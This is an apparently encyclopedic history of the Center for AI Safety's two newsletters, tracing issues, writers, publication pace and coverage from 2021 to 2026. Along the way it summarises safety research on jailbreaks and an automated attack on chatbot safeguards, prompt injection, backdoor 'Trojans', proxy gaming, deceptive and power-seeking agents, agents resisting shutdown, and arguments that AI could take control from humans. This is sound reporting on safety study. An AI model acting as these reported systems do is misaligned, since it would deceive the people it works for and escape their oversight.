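# The ML Safety Newsletter and the AI Safety Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety

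## The ML Safety Newsletter before it had a companion, 2021 to early 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does technical research on the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to get other researchers to work on them. It publishes two newsletters. The ML Safety Newsletter began in 2021 and summarises technical papers for people who work in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The AI Safety Newsletter began in April 2023 and reports policy, industry news and some research for readers without a technical background. On that newsletter's home page, CAIS recommends the older one for "highly technical safety news".

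Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, started the ML Safety Newsletter. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In his biography for a talk titled *ML Safety*, he lists work that many machine learning researchers would have known even if they didn't care about safety. He helped create the GELU, a small mathematical function used in neural networks, including BERT, GPT and other well-known models. He also worked on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare models. He was already an insider in the field, so the early issues read like a researcher writing to colleagues.

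### A newsletter for people not yet interested in safety

The first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, took its name from the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences. Hendrycks said in the issue's opening sentence that he was writing a monthly newsletter on empirical safety research that would be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community", as part of a wider effort at "community building".

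In practice, "empirical" meant papers that report experiments on existing models. The word "palatable" suggests that Hendrycks expected a good part of his audience to find talk of AI safety speculative or off-putting. The first issue contains nothing about human extinction or machines seizing power. It contains accuracy figures, new benchmarks and a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, roughly what a machine learning researcher would have expected from any digest in the field.

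In September 2021, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which listed research problems they thought were ready to be worked on. Hendrycks summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a separate digest of safety research, and explained that it aimed to make the case for safety to "the broader machine learning research community", the same phrase he used in his own newsletter. His newsletter could then keep adding examples to the paper's longer argument, sorted under the paper's four headings.

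### How an issue was built

The table gives the four areas as the paper defines them, with what Hendrycks put under each in issue 1.

| Area | What research in it tries to do | Lead item in issue 1 | Further links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Make models withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events | An image classifier that copes better with unfamiliar pictures | 4 |
| Monitoring | Detect malicious use, check predictions and discover unexpected abilities in a model | TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness | 4 |
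| Alignment | Build models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely | Models that exploit flaws in the objective their designers gave them | 2 |
| External safety | Use machine learning against risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks | None | 2 |

A lead item had a paragraph of summary, usually with a figure from the paper. The links below it had one line each, so twelve of the issue's fifteen papers got a sentence or less. External safety received little coverage from the start. Hendrycks only linked to a study of security flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and to a system for improving decisions.

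The TruthfulQA item shows how much background knowledge Hendrycks expected of his readers. TruthfulQA tests whether a language model repeats common misconceptions. Hendrycks reported that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, does imitate human misconceptions, and that larger models do so more often. The only figure he gave was that GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), did 17% worse on the benchmark than a model with 125 million.

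Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people have written, so the model learns to continue text as a person would. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the likely continuation is that false claim, and a larger model, being better at prediction, is more likely to produce it. Hendrycks concluded that "simply training more capable models may make the problem worse", and that a simple objective can accidentally produce a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its makers wanted.

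A newcomer would have struggled with this item. It includes no sample question and no explanation of how the benchmark's makers scored answers. It is also unclear whether "17% worse" means seventeen percentage points or 17% below the smaller model's score. None of this would have troubled a reader who was going to open the paper anyway. The finding concerned the models of 2021, which were trained to predict text and little else, and it is poor evidence about the systems that replaced them.

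A benchmark of truthfulness was classified under monitoring rather than alignment because Hendrycks and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, treat honest output as a tool for the people who supervise a model. Supervisors need to know when to trust the model and when to overrule it, and they can't judge that if its statements misrepresent what it has learned.

In the lead item on robustness, Hendrycks described a Vision Transformer, a type of image-recognition network, that also received a simplified encoding of each picture. The added encoding raised the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary photographs from 33.0% to 44.8% on a collection of cartoons, origami, paintings and toys. He wrote that why this works so well "is unclear". For the lead item on alignment, he chose a paper on proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing badly at the goal itself.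 The paper reports proxy gaming in a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID response, an Atari game and a simulated controller for blood glucose.

He defined proxy gaming but not Vision Transformers, ResNets or vector-quantized encoders. In issue 3 he likewise carefully explained "Trojans", models with a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger at will, but assumed readers knew what a ConvNet was. These choices fit the audience he named, people fluent in machine learning and new to safety.

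### What changed in the following issues

The newsletter dropped external safety, one of the scheme's four parts, from issues 2, 3 and 4. It came back in the second half of 2022 under a new name, "systemic safety", which Hendrycks and colleagues also adopted in a later version of their paper. Issue 5 has a one-sentence definition of it, and issue 6 has a full item on Autocast, a benchmark that tests whether models can forecast world events. The models answered 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 92% for human experts and 50% for random guessing. The link to safety is indirect, since the hope is that better forecasts might keep political leaders from rash decisions in a crisis. By issue 7 the heading covered work that mattered to safety but did not fit the other areas, including an experiment in which simulated agents learned to avoid poisonous berries faster when their society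 also had a pointless taboo against a harmless berry.

Hendrycks also covered more research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a network, than his own views would suggest. Years later, commenting on a forum as Dan H, he wrote that he had long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece, and had left interpretability out of the 2021 paper for that reason. The newsletter included it under monitoring. The study in issue 2 did suit a sceptic, since it found that feature visualisations, artificial images meant to show what a part of a network responds to, helped people predict the network's behaviour only slightly, about as much as ordinary photographs did. But issue 4 had "many new interpretability papers" in its title, and issue 8 opened with an attempt to find the parts of GPT-2 small, an early language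 model, that identify the indirect object of a sentence.

One paper in issue 7 followed up on TruthfulQA by examining whether a model that repeats a popular falsehood still has the correct answer stored internally. The paper's method searches the model's internal activity for a direction along which a statement and its negation always get opposite truth values. Reading answers from that direction outperformed asking the model directly by 4% on average, which suggested that language models encode more about what is true than their output shows. The newsletter's writers were encouraged but did not call the method a lie detector. The direction might track a falsehood the model tends to repeat rather than what it has learned, and a future model that knew of the method could adapt to it.

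Hendrycks often made such judgements, and they were a large part of what the newsletter offered beyond a list of links. In issue 3 he praised a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but pointed out that it hadn't been put through the harder test, in which the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. In issue 2 he discussed a Meta paper on repeatedly patching a model with examples it gets wrong, and concluded from the diminishing returns that this was an "impractical path towards human-level reliability". The same issue covered his own work on a project that labelled moral and immoral acts in text adventure games, where roughly 17% of the rewarded actions were immoral. He made his authorship clear by writing "we", but readers got no outside assessment of that paper.

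The longest piece of criticism, in issue 6, concerns goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one, and then pursues that goal competently in a new setting. The paper under discussion distinguished this from ordinary failures of capability, where an agent breaks down or gets stuck. The newsletter objected that the distinction may not hold. It argued that future agents will have recovery routines that keep them moving, so a simple error of perception could carry an agent a long way in the wrong direction and look just like a wrong goal. If so, work presented as preventing goal misgeneralization might mostly make systems more capable. A commenter on the forum copy replied that one can ask whether the model "knew" its designers would not want the action, but conceded that this test mostly does not work yet. The objection seems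 right about the definition as it stood then. Whether the proposed test rescues the definition depends on being able to tell what a model knows, which was the open problem in issue 7.

Over the same period, the newsletter gradually began to cover the subject that Hendrycks had kept out of issue 1. Issue 3 had a single line on power-seeking. Issue 5, a special edition on prizes, announced $100,000 in prizes for a workshop, half of it reserved for papers that explained their relevance to catastrophic or existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or future). The six competitions in that issue also included a $625,000 one for forecasting and one from the FTX Future Fund with single prizes of up to $1.5 million. Issue 6 reported a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction. Nearly half of them put it at 10%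 or more, and a quarter put it at zero. Citing the survey was a shrewd way to raise the subject with this audience, because the people expressing concern were the readers' own colleagues.

### From "I" to CAIS, and the end of "monthly"

The newsletter's opening statement of purpose changed little. In issue 1 Hendrycks wrote "I am writing a monthly safety newsletter". In issue 2 he dropped only the word "monthly", and he kept the "I" through issue 4. Issues 5 and 6 have no such statement, though issue 6 includes a job advertisement in which CAIS describes its two tasks as doing technical research and spreading concern for safety in the wider machine learning research community. The statement returned in issue 7, beginning "CAIS is writing".

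The forum copy of issue 6 appeared under Hendrycks's own account, Dan H, and the copy of issue 7 under an account called joshc. An account name is weak evidence of who wrote the summaries, but together with the change of pronoun it suggests that Hendrycks had help by the winter of 2022–23.

The dates of the issues are partly inferred from their contents. Issue 1 rounds up papers newly submitted to a conference that takes submissions in the autumn, and it uses the headings of the September 2021 paper, so October 2021 is a reasonable estimate. Issue 2 came out before 10 January 2022, because Hendrycks listed a grant deadline on that day as upcoming. Issue 5 came out before a deadline of 30 September 2022. Issue 9 describes the AI Safety Newsletter as "just launched", which puts it in or very near April 2023.

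The newsletter published nine issues in about eighteen months, with an average gap of roughly two and a quarter months. An error of a month in the date of the first or last issue would change that average by only about four days. Monthly publication, as originally promised, would have brought it to issue 19 by then, but the newsletter dropped the word "monthly" within about three months of first using it.

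The newsletter probably came out more often after issue 5. If that issue appeared shortly before its September deadline, the first four gaps between issues averaged nearly three months and the next four less than two, so the pace increased at about the time "CAIS" replaced "I" in the newsletter's text. In issue 4 Hendrycks announced a Reddit forum where new safety papers would be added several times a week, with a matching Twitter feed. These gave readers a faster source of papers and may have taken some pressure off the newsletter.

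Issue 9 changed the newsletter's statement of purpose again. The aim was now to make the research "accessible" to the broader machine learning community instead of "palatable", and a new line below directed readers to a non-technical newsletter from the same organisation.

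## The launch of the AI Safety Newsletter and the first division of roles, 2023

The Center for AI Safety launched the AI Safety Newsletter on 10 April 2023. Issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter followed less than a day later, on 11 April, according to the archive of the discussion forum LessWrong (2023). Both dates are from the forum copies, so subscribers may have received the emails slightly earlier.

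The Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #1* a little over four months after ChatGPT's public release, when many people outside the field had started to ask about AI. It introduced the newsletter to these readers with a line that it kept for later issues: "We discuss developments in AI and AI safety. No technical background required." Three items followed, on public opinion, ChatGPT plugins and jobs.

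The opinion item cited surveys showing worry about AI. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and in a Monmouth University poll, 55% supported a federal agency to govern AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The item also cited a 2022 survey, apparently the one in issue 6 of the technical newsletter, in which 48% of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. It omitted the much lower median and the many answers of zero. It also quoted an analogy from an NBC interview about boarding a plane when half of its engineers see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. The comparison is loose because the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built yet.

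Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and operate programs such as Gmail. The writers pointed out that a model that can only produce text needs a person to act on what it writes, and that plugins remove this need. Users already knew "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and with plugins a jailbroken model could carry out a harmful plan as well as describe one. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps. The writers thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on its competitor, though the only evidence they gave was the timing.

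For the jobs item, they summarised the paper "GPTs are GPTs", which estimated that 80% of American workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks. Tools such as plugins raised the share of potentially exposed jobs from 14% to 46%. The writers noted that the paper measured what the technology could do and did not consider whether anyone would or should use it. J.P. Morgan, New York City's public schools and Italy had already banned ChatGPT.

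### The first writers

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where CAIS also posted its newsletters, the only name on issue 1 is Akash. This is Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher who had earlier studied technology and mental health as a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania. On LessWrong, the same issue appears under ozhang, Oliver Zhang's account, so neither copy is good evidence of who wrote it.

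From issue 2, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed four people: Oliver Z, Dan H (Hendrycks), Akash and aogara (Aidan O'Gara). In his forum profile, O'Gara described himself as a research engineering intern at CAIS who was "helping to write the AI Safety Newsletter" while studying computer science and economics at the University of Southern California. His later biography at the grant-making organisation Longview, *Aidan O'Gara*, also mentions research at CAIS.

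The group soon shrank. Zhang was no longer in the Effective Altruism Forum byline from issue 4, when an account in CAIS's name was listed first, and Wasil was last listed on issue 8 at the end of May. Hendrycks and O'Gara were listed most regularly for the rest of the year. Corin Katzke joined them on some issues from July, and Allison Huang on two in November and December.

O'Gara and Hendrycks also signed issue 10 of the ML Safety Newsletter. According to aogara's list of posts, it appeared on 13 September 2023, between two issues of the AI Safety Newsletter that they also signed, dated 5 and 19 September. So although CAIS divided the newsletters by reader and subject, it did not give each a separate team.

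### How CAIS described the difference

In issue 9 of the technical newsletter, the Center for AI Safety first called the new publication "non-technical", then described it as more frequent, written for a broader audience and covering "developments beyond technical papers". The Center repeated the longer description in issue 10. That description is more accurate, since a newsletter can go beyond technical papers and still include them. On LessWrong, the Center also promised a weekly newsletter on policy, world events and "the latest safety research".

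Some issues of the AI Safety Newsletter read like a policy bulletin. Issue 3 covered Senator Chuck Schumer's draft framework for AI, the European Union's AI Act and new Chinese rules, along with company news such as the merger of Google's two AI laboratories. Issue 22, *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, published in September, was entirely about hearings, bills and laws.

Other issues contained plenty of research. *AI Safety Newsletter #4* reprinted the full abstract of a paper on how AI systems persuade people, and included the case of a man who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The technical newsletter had linked to the same paper with two sentences of description. In October, *AI Safety Newsletter #23* introduced representation engineering, a method from the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators for understanding and controlling a model without dissecting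 each of its calculations.

### One paper, two summaries

Hendrycks's paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" appeared in both newsletters that April. He argued that companies and militaries under competitive pressure will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection operates wherever systems compete and vary, and it usually gives selfish species an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. The AI agents that last would therefore probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people. If they were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

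The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote less about the paper for newcomers than for researchers. The summary in its technical newsletter has about 130 words, all by the newsletter's writers. The item in *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published a week later, has about 360 words, but about 260 of them are the paper's abstract.

Neither version requires any mathematics or knowledge of how models work, but the technical summary assumes that readers know other arguments about AI risk. It notes that many of those arguments concern a single system seeking power, whereas Hendrycks imagined many agents interacting. This comparison helps only readers who have already met the single-system argument.

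The writers explained the argument to general readers in two steps. Competition may weaken safety measures until selection decides which agents survive, and selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. They raised the objection that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants. According to the paper, AI development is not such a case, but the writers did not explain why. This is a serious gap, because a sceptic could answer that developers choose which systems to keep and might select for obedience, as breeders have done with dogs.

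Readers of both newsletters learned that humanity might lose control. The technical summary mentions only "some potential ways to counteract evolutionary forces". The abstract in the general newsletter names them: careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. It also includes Hendrycks's conclusion that these steps, or others that solve the same problems, will be necessary. Neither newsletter criticized the paper, but the general one did identify its author as the director of CAIS, which the technical summary left out.

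In June, *AI Safety Newsletter #9* covered the argument more fully for newcomers. It used an example from social media to explain the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits spread better than others.

Both issues also covered MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures deception, power-seeking and other unethical behaviour in agents playing text-based games. The rewriting for a general audience is easier to see here. The technical newsletter compared agents trained by "goal optimization" with language models trained by "next-token prediction", which may produce toxic text. The general newsletter used nearly the same sentence, but wrote that the agents learn "to optimize goals" and the language models learn "to mimic human writings".

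The general item is roughly 75 words long, against 230 for the researchers' version, and would have left its readers with a gloomier picture. Researchers read that agents "may exhibit" such behaviour, and that an artificial conscience and ethical prompts had reduced it, with ample room for improvement. General readers read that language models "often behave" this way and that work on the problem was "still in its infancy", but not that these methods had partly worked.

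### What stayed in the technical newsletter

Much of issue 9 would have been difficult for the general audience. The first item was the tuned lens, a method for tracking how a language model's prediction changes from layer to layer. A model processes text through a stack of layers and gives its prediction only at the end. The tuned lens applies a fitted adjustment to an intermediate layer's output and passes the result through the model's final step, which shows researchers the word the model would predict at that stage.

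Another item covered a paper on building preferences about toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code into the first stage of training. Developers usually train a model on whatever text is available and correct its bad behavior afterwards. One of the paper's methods cut undesirable content by a factor of about ten while maintaining performance.

Issue 9 also described a way to verify large training runs. Chips in data centres would periodically record the contents of their memory, and developers would show inspectors that those records came from permitted training methods, without directly disclosing their data. The issue noted that the scheme presumes a standard for what counts as a safe training run, and that no such standard existed.

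Five months later, issue 10 opened with an automatic way to defeat the safeguards on chatbots. Its inventors worked on Llama 2, whose internals they could inspect. They calculated which changes to a string of text would make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request, made them, and tried the resulting strings on other companies' models. The strings worked against GPT-4 in 47% of cases and against Google's PaLM-2 in 66%, but against Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1%. The newsletter's writers doubted there would be a quick fix, because researchers had published several thousand papers on such attacks over the previous decade, mostly without securing image classifiers, and because people who test their own defences have an incentive to attack them weakly.

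The next item supported that pessimism. Researchers had devised eighteen new attacks on image classifiers to test how well models withstand attacks their makers did not foresee. An older network, ResNet-50, scored 1%, and a much larger modern one scored 19.1%. The best, DINOv2, reached 27.7%, although nobody had trained it to resist attacks.

Issue 10 also had shorter items on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data and on making answers more truthful by shifting a model's internal activity while it runs. The more truthful models more often refused to answer, which made them somewhat less helpful.

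Readers of both newsletters had already seen some of the other items in issue 10 of the technical newsletter. *AI Safety Newsletter #10*, dated 13 June, led with a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether chatbots could help people make pandemic pathogens. Nine days later, *AI Safety Newsletter #11* was devoted to the Center for AI Safety's own overview of catastrophic AI risks, which got a single paragraph in the technical newsletter in September. The title of *AI Safety Newsletter #17* suggests that it also covered the chatbot attack.

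| Research | ML Safety Newsletter | AI Safety Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection and AI | Issue 9, 11 April | Issue 2, 18 April |
| MACHIAVELLI benchmark | Issue 9, 11 April | Issue 2, 18 April |
| Persuasion by AI | Issue 9, 11 April | Issue 4, 2 May |
| Chatbots and pathogens | Issue 10, 13 September | Issue 10, 13 June |
| Overview of catastrophic risks | Issue 10, 13 September | Issue 11, 22 June |
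| Automatic attacks on safeguards | Issue 10, 13 September | Issue 17, 1 August |

In April, the technical ML Safety Newsletter reported research one to three weeks before the AI Safety Newsletter, which was written for beginners. By September, the ML Safety Newsletter was six to thirteen weeks behind on these subjects.

### From weekly to fortnightly

The general newsletter was quicker mainly because it came out often. Issues 1 to 21 appeared between 10 April and 5 September, an average of 7.4 days apart. The Effective Altruism Forum's list lacks issues 10, 11, 15 and 19, but the Center for AI Safety's own archive has all four, so the issue numbers give a reliable count. The writers seem to have missed only one week, in August.

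After issue 21, the newsletter came out less often. The next five issues each appeared 13 to 15 days after the previous one, 14.2 days on average, with issue 26 published on 15 November. CAIS finished the year with issue 28 on 23 December.

The ML Safety Newsletter went 155 days between issues 9 and 10, more than twice its earlier average, while CAIS published twenty issues of the AI Safety Newsletter. Issue 10 came out in September, in the first week that month without an AI Safety Newsletter. O'Gara and Hendrycks signed both newsletters, so work on one may have delayed the other, but a single technical issue does not explain why the AI Safety Newsletter continued to have two-week gaps into November. CAIS was still publishing it every two weeks in the autumn of 2026.

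## The technical newsletter slows while the general one grows, late 2023 to early 2025

After issue 10 on 13 September 2023, the technical ML Safety Newsletter almost disappeared from the forums where the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had been posting it. Between then and 16 May 2024, CAIS posted fourteen issues of the general AI Safety Newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum and none of the technical one. Over the following months, up to the autumn, Dan H (Hendrycks) posted issues 36 to 42 of the general newsletter on LessWrong, but no technical issues.

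The newsletter was still running. Reletter's *ML Safety Newsletter*, a page in a directory of email newsletters, dates issue 14 to about the middle of 2025. It counts eighteen issues through issue 18, so CAIS did not skip any numbers. Issues 11, 12 and 13 must therefore have come out during those 21 months, perhaps by email alone or on the forums under another account. Their exact dates, authors and contents are uncertain.

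Issues 10 and 14 are roughly 640 days apart, an average of about 160 days between issues. At least one of the four intervals must have lasted five months or more, and if the three missing issues came out close together, the longest could have been well over a year. The average is nearly the same as the 155 days between issues 9 and 10, so the slowdown seems to date from April 2023, when CAIS launched the second newsletter, rather than from the following winter.

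Some readers thought the newsletter had ended. Lizka (2023), in *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, listed it in a footnote of "no longer active newsletters", next to the Alignment Newsletter, where Hendrycks had once summarised his 2021 paper. Lizka, who ran a newsletter on effective altruism, first posted the list on 1 May 2023, less than three weeks after issue 9, so this entry almost certainly comes from a later revision. The list put the AI Safety Newsletter first in its section for a general audience. For regular summaries of safety research, readers still had Daniel Paleka's "AI safety takes", which Lizka described as appearing every month or two.

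### The general newsletter in 2024

CAIS published eighteen issues of the AI Safety Newsletter between 23 December 2023 (issue 28) and 19 December 2024 (issue 45), about one every three weeks.

| Newsletter | Issues | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Newsletter | 1 to 9 | Autumn 2021 to April 2023 | About 68 days |
| ML Safety Newsletter | 9 to 10 | April to September 2023 | 155 days |
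| ML Safety Newsletter | 10 to 14 | September 2023 to mid-2025 | About 160 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 1 to 21 | April to September 2023 | 7.4 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 21 to 26 | September to November 2023 | 14.2 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 28 to 45 | December 2023 to December 2024 | 21.3 days |

The general newsletter slowed slightly more in proportion than the technical one. It went from weekly to every three weeks, while the gaps between technical issues grew a little more than twofold. Subscribers would still have noticed the technical newsletter's slowdown more, because five months is a much longer wait than three weeks.

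The longest gap between issues of the general newsletter in the first five months of 2024 was 36 days, from 7 March to 12 April. During those weeks the Center for AI Safety posted a long essay on AI and cybersecurity and announced SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. It had posted a similar essay on biosecurity in late February. This other work may have delayed the newsletter, since the same small organisation was producing all of it.

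### Subscribers

*AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, reported that the center's two newsletters had over 7,500 subscribers. *AISN #45* (2024), its next annual review, reported that the general newsletter alone had more than 24,000 and that this number had tripled during the year. It did not mention the ML Safety Newsletter.

These figures don't quite agree. If 24,000 was three times the number at the start of the year, the general newsletter began 2024 with about 8,000 subscribers, more than the round figure CAIS had just given for both newsletters. Rounding could explain the difference, or CAIS may have compared the new number with the old combined one. Either way, the general newsletter probably had most of the subscribers by the end of 2023, when it was only eight months old.

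CAIS also changed how it classified the newsletters. In 2023, it listed both under advocacy, as a way of giving the public accurate information. This was an odd category for the technical newsletter, which Hendrycks had started to build a community of researchers. In 2024, it listed the general newsletter under field-building, its heading for work that supports the research community, alongside conference workshops and free computing for researchers.

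### Technical research for general readers

While the technical newsletter appeared rarely, the general one regularly covered research. Five or six of the eighteen titles from issue 28 to issue 45 mention a study or a technical finding, and issue 23 had covered representation engineering in October 2023. Several of the most prominent items discussed CAIS's own papers.

CAIS was willing to leave a lot out of the summary of representation engineering in its 2023 review. A language model uses two kinds of numbers: weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which the model computes for each text. Researchers can steer a model by changing either. In a forum comment, Dan H corrected the impression that representation engineering changes only activations. He explained that "representation" covers both, and that many of the best-performing versions modify the weights.

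For its subscribers, the Center for AI Safety replaced all of this with "controlling the internals of models". It reported that researchers could make a model lie or be honest, and that in experiments they had made models more truthful, more ethical and more averse to power. A newcomer can follow that without knowing what a weight is. But the summary has no figures, so the reader can't tell how much more truthful the models became, or whether they got worse at anything else.

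CAIS also called the work "the first paper" to control a model's internals in this way. But three weeks before issue 23, issue 10 of its ML Safety Newsletter had covered a method for making models more honest by editing their activations as they run. CAIS may have meant that no earlier paper had used such edits to make models lie as well as tell the truth. Someone who read only the general newsletter had no reason to notice the discrepancy.

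Issue 32, in March 2024, covered hazardous knowledge in language models. CAIS and its collaborators had built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy Benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The benchmark tests related knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a test that asked for actual weapons instructions would itself be dangerous to publish. Researchers treat a high score as a sign that the model could help someone do harm. A low score is reassuring only if models that lack the related knowledge also lack the dangerous knowledge.

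The paper also proposed a method called RMU for removing such knowledge from a model. Critics on LessWrong complained that its makers had oversold it and that other researchers had found a much simpler version within days. Dan H replied that the simplification was real but small. One part of the formula now had two terms instead of three, and the method performed as well as before.

He also conceded that, after testing RMU for a month, he had gradually come to see it as "just doing a bit of unlearning". He described unlearning as finding a concept and deleting it, and circuit-breaking as finding a concept and putting an internal tripwire around it. RMU was closer to circuit-breaking, since it destroyed some of the information a model needs to use its hazardous knowledge, but that information could be recovered.

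This qualification matters to any company considering releasing a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can try to restore what the developers removed. Hendrycks used to put such caveats in the technical newsletter, beside the result. In 2024 he made this one in a forum thread and added that he would not check the replies because he spent too much time typing "for just a few viewers".

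Issue 38 included an item on circuit breakers, a defence built on the tripwire idea. They interrupt a model when it begins to produce dangerous output. In its 2024 review, the Center for AI Safety called the research a breakthrough and reported that contestants in a prize competition had needed twenty thousand attempts to jailbreak a protected model. Hendrycks was more measured on the forum. He said his team had found a jailbreak by hand after working on the released model for about a week, and he denied having claimed that none were left. He still thought defending language models was proving easier than he had expected, especially compared with the extremely slow progress on image classifiers.

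Issue 40 covered "Safetywashing", a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety. "Safetywashing" compared benchmark scores with models' general capabilities and with the amount of computing used to train them. If scores on a safety benchmark correlate closely with general capability, a developer can raise them just by building a larger model and present the improvement as progress on safety. According to the Center for AI Safety, scores on most language model benchmarks have this close correlation, including those meant to measure safety.

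A correlated benchmark can still be useful, since an important property may also improve as models grow. But a rising score on it is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything. The machine learning researchers who design and cite benchmarks most needed to hear this, and they were the audience Hendrycks had in mind when he started the technical newsletter. That newsletter had featured benchmarks since its first issue, but the argument against many of them appeared in the general newsletter, which promised "No technical background required".

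The general newsletter also carried teaching material. Issue 36 included "Chapter 1: An Overview of Catastrophic Risks", and later titles mention safety engineering, machine ethics, AI governance and complex systems. These look like instalments from *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the textbook CAIS published that December for readers outside machine learning.

### Possible reasons for the slowdown

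CAIS gave no reason for the technical newsletter's slowdown in either annual review, so any explanation is an inference.

The most likely reason for the slowdown is staff time, since O'Gara and Hendrycks were writing for both newsletters. Summarising a technical paper well means reading it closely and judging its experiments, and the people at CAIS able to do that had other work. In 2024, the organisation published research on at least five subjects and began collecting questions from more than 1,200 contributors for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult AI benchmark.

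The general newsletter gained writers. In early 2025, Reletter listed O'Gara, Hendrycks, Corin Katzke, Alexa Pan, Andrew Zeng and Julius Simonelli. Pan, Zeng and Simonelli were not in the 2023 bylines, so they probably joined in 2024 or very early in 2025. According to their short biographies, Katzke is an AI governance researcher and Zeng is an AI policy researcher studying at Stanford. Writers with these interests could keep a policy newsletter going, but were not necessarily suited to reviving a digest of machine learning papers.

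CAIS also put more work into advocacy. In 2023, it published the statement on extinction risk that made the front page of the *New York Times*, and it advised the British government on its AI safety summit. In 2024, it launched its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbied Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and cosponsored SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. The general newsletter covered the bill from its introduction, in issue 31, to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto, in issue 42.

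This must have taken up some of Hendrycks's time, but it doesn't explain the slowdown by itself. The technical newsletter had slowed well before the Action Fund existed. CAIS also kept publishing papers throughout, which suggests that advocacy didn't simply displace technical work. At least three papers in its 2024 review, on hazardous knowledge, circuit breakers and automated testing, were accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences.

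The technical newsletter may also have slowed because the general one took over part of its research reporting. An issue of the technical newsletter had typically covered half a dozen papers or more, mostly by outside researchers, whereas in the general newsletter research was usually one item among several and often CAIS's own. Readers who relied on the general newsletter in 2024 would have had a fair idea of CAIS's work but a much less complete one of the rest of the field.

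CAIS may also have felt less need for a newsletter to reach researchers. By late 2024, its free computing cluster had supported around 350 researchers and contributed to 109 papers. CAIS also ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents at NeurIPS, which drew 51 submissions, and hosted social events at ICML and ICLR that an estimated 200 or more researchers attended. In 2021, Hendrycks was trying to interest people who mostly did not work on safety, and three years later many of them were coming to CAIS. They still needed a way to keep up with the growing number of papers, though, which the cluster and social events did not provide.

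## The technical newsletter returns, 2025 to 2026

CAIS began publishing the ML Safety Newsletter regularly again in mid-2025. Issue 14 led with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Reletter gives approximate ages for issues 15 and 16, which suggest that they came out in late summer and early autumn, about a month apart. Exact dates are available from issue 17 onward, because the newsletter's new writer, Alice Blair, posted copies on LessWrong.

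| Issue | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | About June 2025 | Protecting agents from prompt injection |
| 15 | August or September 2025 | Harm done by agents that operate computers; agents that drift from their goals or resist shutdown; criticism of research on scheming |
| 16 | September or October 2025 | Forecasting; filtering training data; agents' weakness to attack |
| 17 | 19 November 2025 | Measuring general ability; reducing deception |
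| 18 | 20 January 2026 | Automated testing of safeguards; reading a model's hidden goals; unexpected effects of fine-tuning |
| 19 | 12 March 2026 | Honesty; cybersecurity; theft of models; users who cede decisions to AI |
| 20 | After 12 March 2026 | Uncertain |
| 21 | Probably May 2026 or later | Political manipulation; AI agents turned against their users |

Issues 14 to 19 came out about 54 days apart on average, a third of the average gap during the slow period and somewhat less than the 68 days of the newsletter's first run. But most of the recent issues cover only three or four papers, so subscribers probably didn't hear about more research per month than they did in 2022.

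The ML Safety Newsletter continued after March 2026. CAIS's website has an issue 21, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, and the numbering implies an issue 20. One item in issue 21 is a warning about "possible betrayal" by AI agents. The estimate in the table is based on CAIS's use of the same term in a paper that the AI Safety Newsletter described as recent on 3 June. At the pace of the previous winter, CAIS would have reached issue 23 by late October. If issue 21 was still the latest by then, the newsletter had slowed again.

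### Fewer papers, more explanation

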